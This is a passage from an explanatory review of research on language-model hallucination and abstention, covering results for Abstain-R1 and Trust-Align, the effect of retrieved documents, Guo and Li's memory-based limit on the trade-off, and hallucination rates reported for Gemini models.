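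Abstain-R1 improved the trade-off, at least compared with its starting model. It gave about 297 fewer wrong answers and only 30 fewer right ones, so it must have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. But much of the change came from its special prompt. With the same prompt, the starting model correctly abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training raised the first figure to 87.7% and lowered the second to 73.1%.

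Thakur and colleagues conclude, less favorably, that training moved all three models along the trade-off without improving it. They compare the three with the best result from any of the other models, which is a demanding standard for a model with 3 billion weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% while attempting 78.7% of answerable questions. They also point out that neither method was designed for this test. Trust-Align abstains whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model knows it. But the search had found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so this can explain only a small part of its abstentions on them.

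Supplying documents improved both sides of the trade-off between abstaining and answering. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, it raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and attempts at answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. Letting the models request more passages lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. For example, when asked about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS-120B abstained after one search, but after further searches it found a page about the Magma Cube and described that instead.

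### A limit set by memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable for some facts. They assume that the facts follow no pattern, that they make up a tiny share of all plausible claims, and that the model has limited memory for them. They also assume a closed world, in which every claim missing from the training data is false. Under these assumptions, the trade-off remains even if the data and training are perfect.

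The model gives every claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Let *K*(*x*) be the share of facts that receive confidence *x*, and *N*(*x*) the share of falsehoods that do. The memory needed is then at least

bits per fact = Σ *K*(*x*) log₂ (*K*(*x*) / *N*(*x*))

A model that accepts every fact and a share *ε* of falsehoods needs log₂(1/*ε*) bits per fact. With 4 bits, it would accept 1 falsehood in 16, so for a birthday it would accept about 23 of the 364 wrong dates along with the right one. With the same 4 bits, it could accept only about 1 falsehood in 1,000, but it would recognize only half of the facts.

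Under the scoring rule normally used to train language models, a model with limited memory does best by recognizing every fact and giving some falsehoods exactly the same confidence, so a confidence threshold can't separate the two. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books.

Like Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate, this limit does not apply to a model that always abstains. But only a model with enough memory could avoid false answers and still give all the right ones. The theorem does not predict any real model's hallucination rate, and it does not cover facts that a model can look up.

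### From small models to the lowest current rates

Researchers tested all of these training methods on open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues' intervention on models with up to 14 billion. Size can matter even within that range. Li and Gu's smallest model scored 80.4% overall after four rounds, but fell to 73.1% by the tenth, below the 75.5% it scored with the instruction alone.

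Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon have hallucination rates of 4% on AA-Omniscience. Indiscriminate caution can't explain these rates unless the models answer very few questions correctly. If Argon gets 40% of the questions right, it answers 4% of the remaining 60% wrong, or about 2.4% of all questions. Fewer than 6% of its attempts would then be wrong, compared with about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. That would mean Argon is good at telling which answers to withhold, an ability that Trust-Align's training hardly improved. Google has not published all the rewards it used, so outsiders can't trace this ability to a particular method.
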